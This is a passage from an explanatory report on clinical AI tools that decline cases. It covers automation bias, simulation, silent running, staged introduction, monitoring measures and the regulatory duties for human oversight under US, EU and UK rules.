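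One remedy for automation bias is to require clinicians to commit to their own judgement first. Karraz and Shahin argue that this cannot work when a tool is silent, because there is no moment at which to ask. A deferral does provide that moment, because the software registers that it has declined and can keep the case open until someone records a finding on the question it left unanswered. Researchers could add this step to Jabbour and colleagues' experiment and see whether missed treatments fall.

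The recommendation that clinicians practise on cases the tool usually keeps also rests on expert opinion, because the evidence that clinicians lose skill remains disputed. Another reason for such practice, according to AHRQ, is that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. The hospital could mix a small share of kept scans into each reader's list, without the tool's answer. Readers would continue to see ordinary cases, and their answers would also serve as a check on the tool. New York requires a similar check on cytotechnologists, in which 10% of the gynaecological slides they call negative are examined again.

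### Simulation, silent running and staged introduction

The thyroid laboratory first tested its software on 503 simulated cases. The software held back 307 of them (61%), each with the right warning. Before going live, the laboratory also ran a trial on 5,913 real specimens, of which the software held back only 23%. The rate was presumably higher in the simulation because many of those cases were chosen to break the rules. Simulation is therefore useful for checking whether held cases go to the right place, but not for estimating how many there will be. Simulations of an AI tool should involve staff as well as the software, and should include planted cases at night and a rehearsed outage.

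In silent running, the tool processes real cases without showing clinicians its output. For the silent run described earlier, the NHS breast screening team required the AI's recall rate to exceed the first reader's by no more than two percentage points, and the predicted number of arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual figure. The AI exceeded the recall limit, so the team adjusted the AI's thresholds. Silent running can show how many cases a tool would decline, but not how staff would handle them, because staff never receive them.

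The Turkish laboratory used a more open version. For about six months, specialists checked every result as usual, with a column beside it showing whether the software would have released it and, if not, why. Across about 1.3 million results, they found that small changes in voltage or water conductivity were slightly shifting the electrolyte results and that the software was approving them. A simulation would probably have missed this fault. The laboratory tightened its limits, then switched on automatic release one test at a time over more than three months. A hospital could introduce an AI tool in the same way, starting with one site in the daytime and adding nights only if the results stay within limits agreed beforehand.

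Four measures would show whether the route works.

| Measure | How to count it | What could hide a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Declined share, by site, scanner and patient group | Declined scans, including those with no output, as a share of all scans | An overall average, if one scanner is failing |
| Time to a human decision | The share of declined cases decided after the deadline | A median, or a clock that stops when someone opens the case |
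| Accuracy on declined cases | A second reading of a random sample, plus later diagnoses, with missed disease separate from false alarms | Accuracy across all cases |
| Cases lost | Scans past the deadline with no decision from anyone | Counting only the cases that staff report |

Differences in accuracy between patient groups take longest to detect. The NHS team found that two months of data from two services were too little for a conclusive analysis, and estimates that each group would need 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Differences in the share of cases the tool declines can be detected sooner. About 700 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the tool declined 10% of cases in one group and 15% in the other. A higher share does not prove harm, but it shows which patients depend more on clinical staff to decide their cases.

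A service that goes digital needs to take particular care not to lose cases. Eight of the nine breast screening services the NHS team interviewed still used paper to move cases between readers, and staff valued it as a check that the right results went out. A hospital that removes the paper should replace it with a daily count that matches each scan to a decision.

### What the rules require

US cytology rules cover declined cases directly. Laboratories must follow the device's instructions, which require full human examination of a slide when the algorithm fails, and that slide then counts towards the daily limit. For medical devices in general, FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers test with representative users any task where a mistake could cause serious harm. Taking over a declined case could be such a task if the manufacturer identifies it as one.

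European device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use. The EU's AI Act will add requirements for human oversight. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These provisions are better suited to a tool that has given an answer than to one that has declined. Article 15 mentions backup plans as a way to make a system robust, but none of the three articles sets a deadline for a declined case or specifies who must receive it.

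Most AI medical devices count as high-risk under the Act, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, and manufacturers must comply with both it and device law. These duties were due to apply to such devices from 2 August 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that an amendment published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, the duties apply from 2 December 2027.

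UK device regulations also require manufacturers to reduce errors in use. In England, two NHS standards have long required a written hazard log and safety case for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. DCB0160 comes closest to the sociotechnical view because it requires the hospital to examine its own staffing and procedures as well as the product. Declined cases fall within that duty, but the log will help the patient only if someone enters "the tool gives no answer, and nobody reads the scan" as a hazard.
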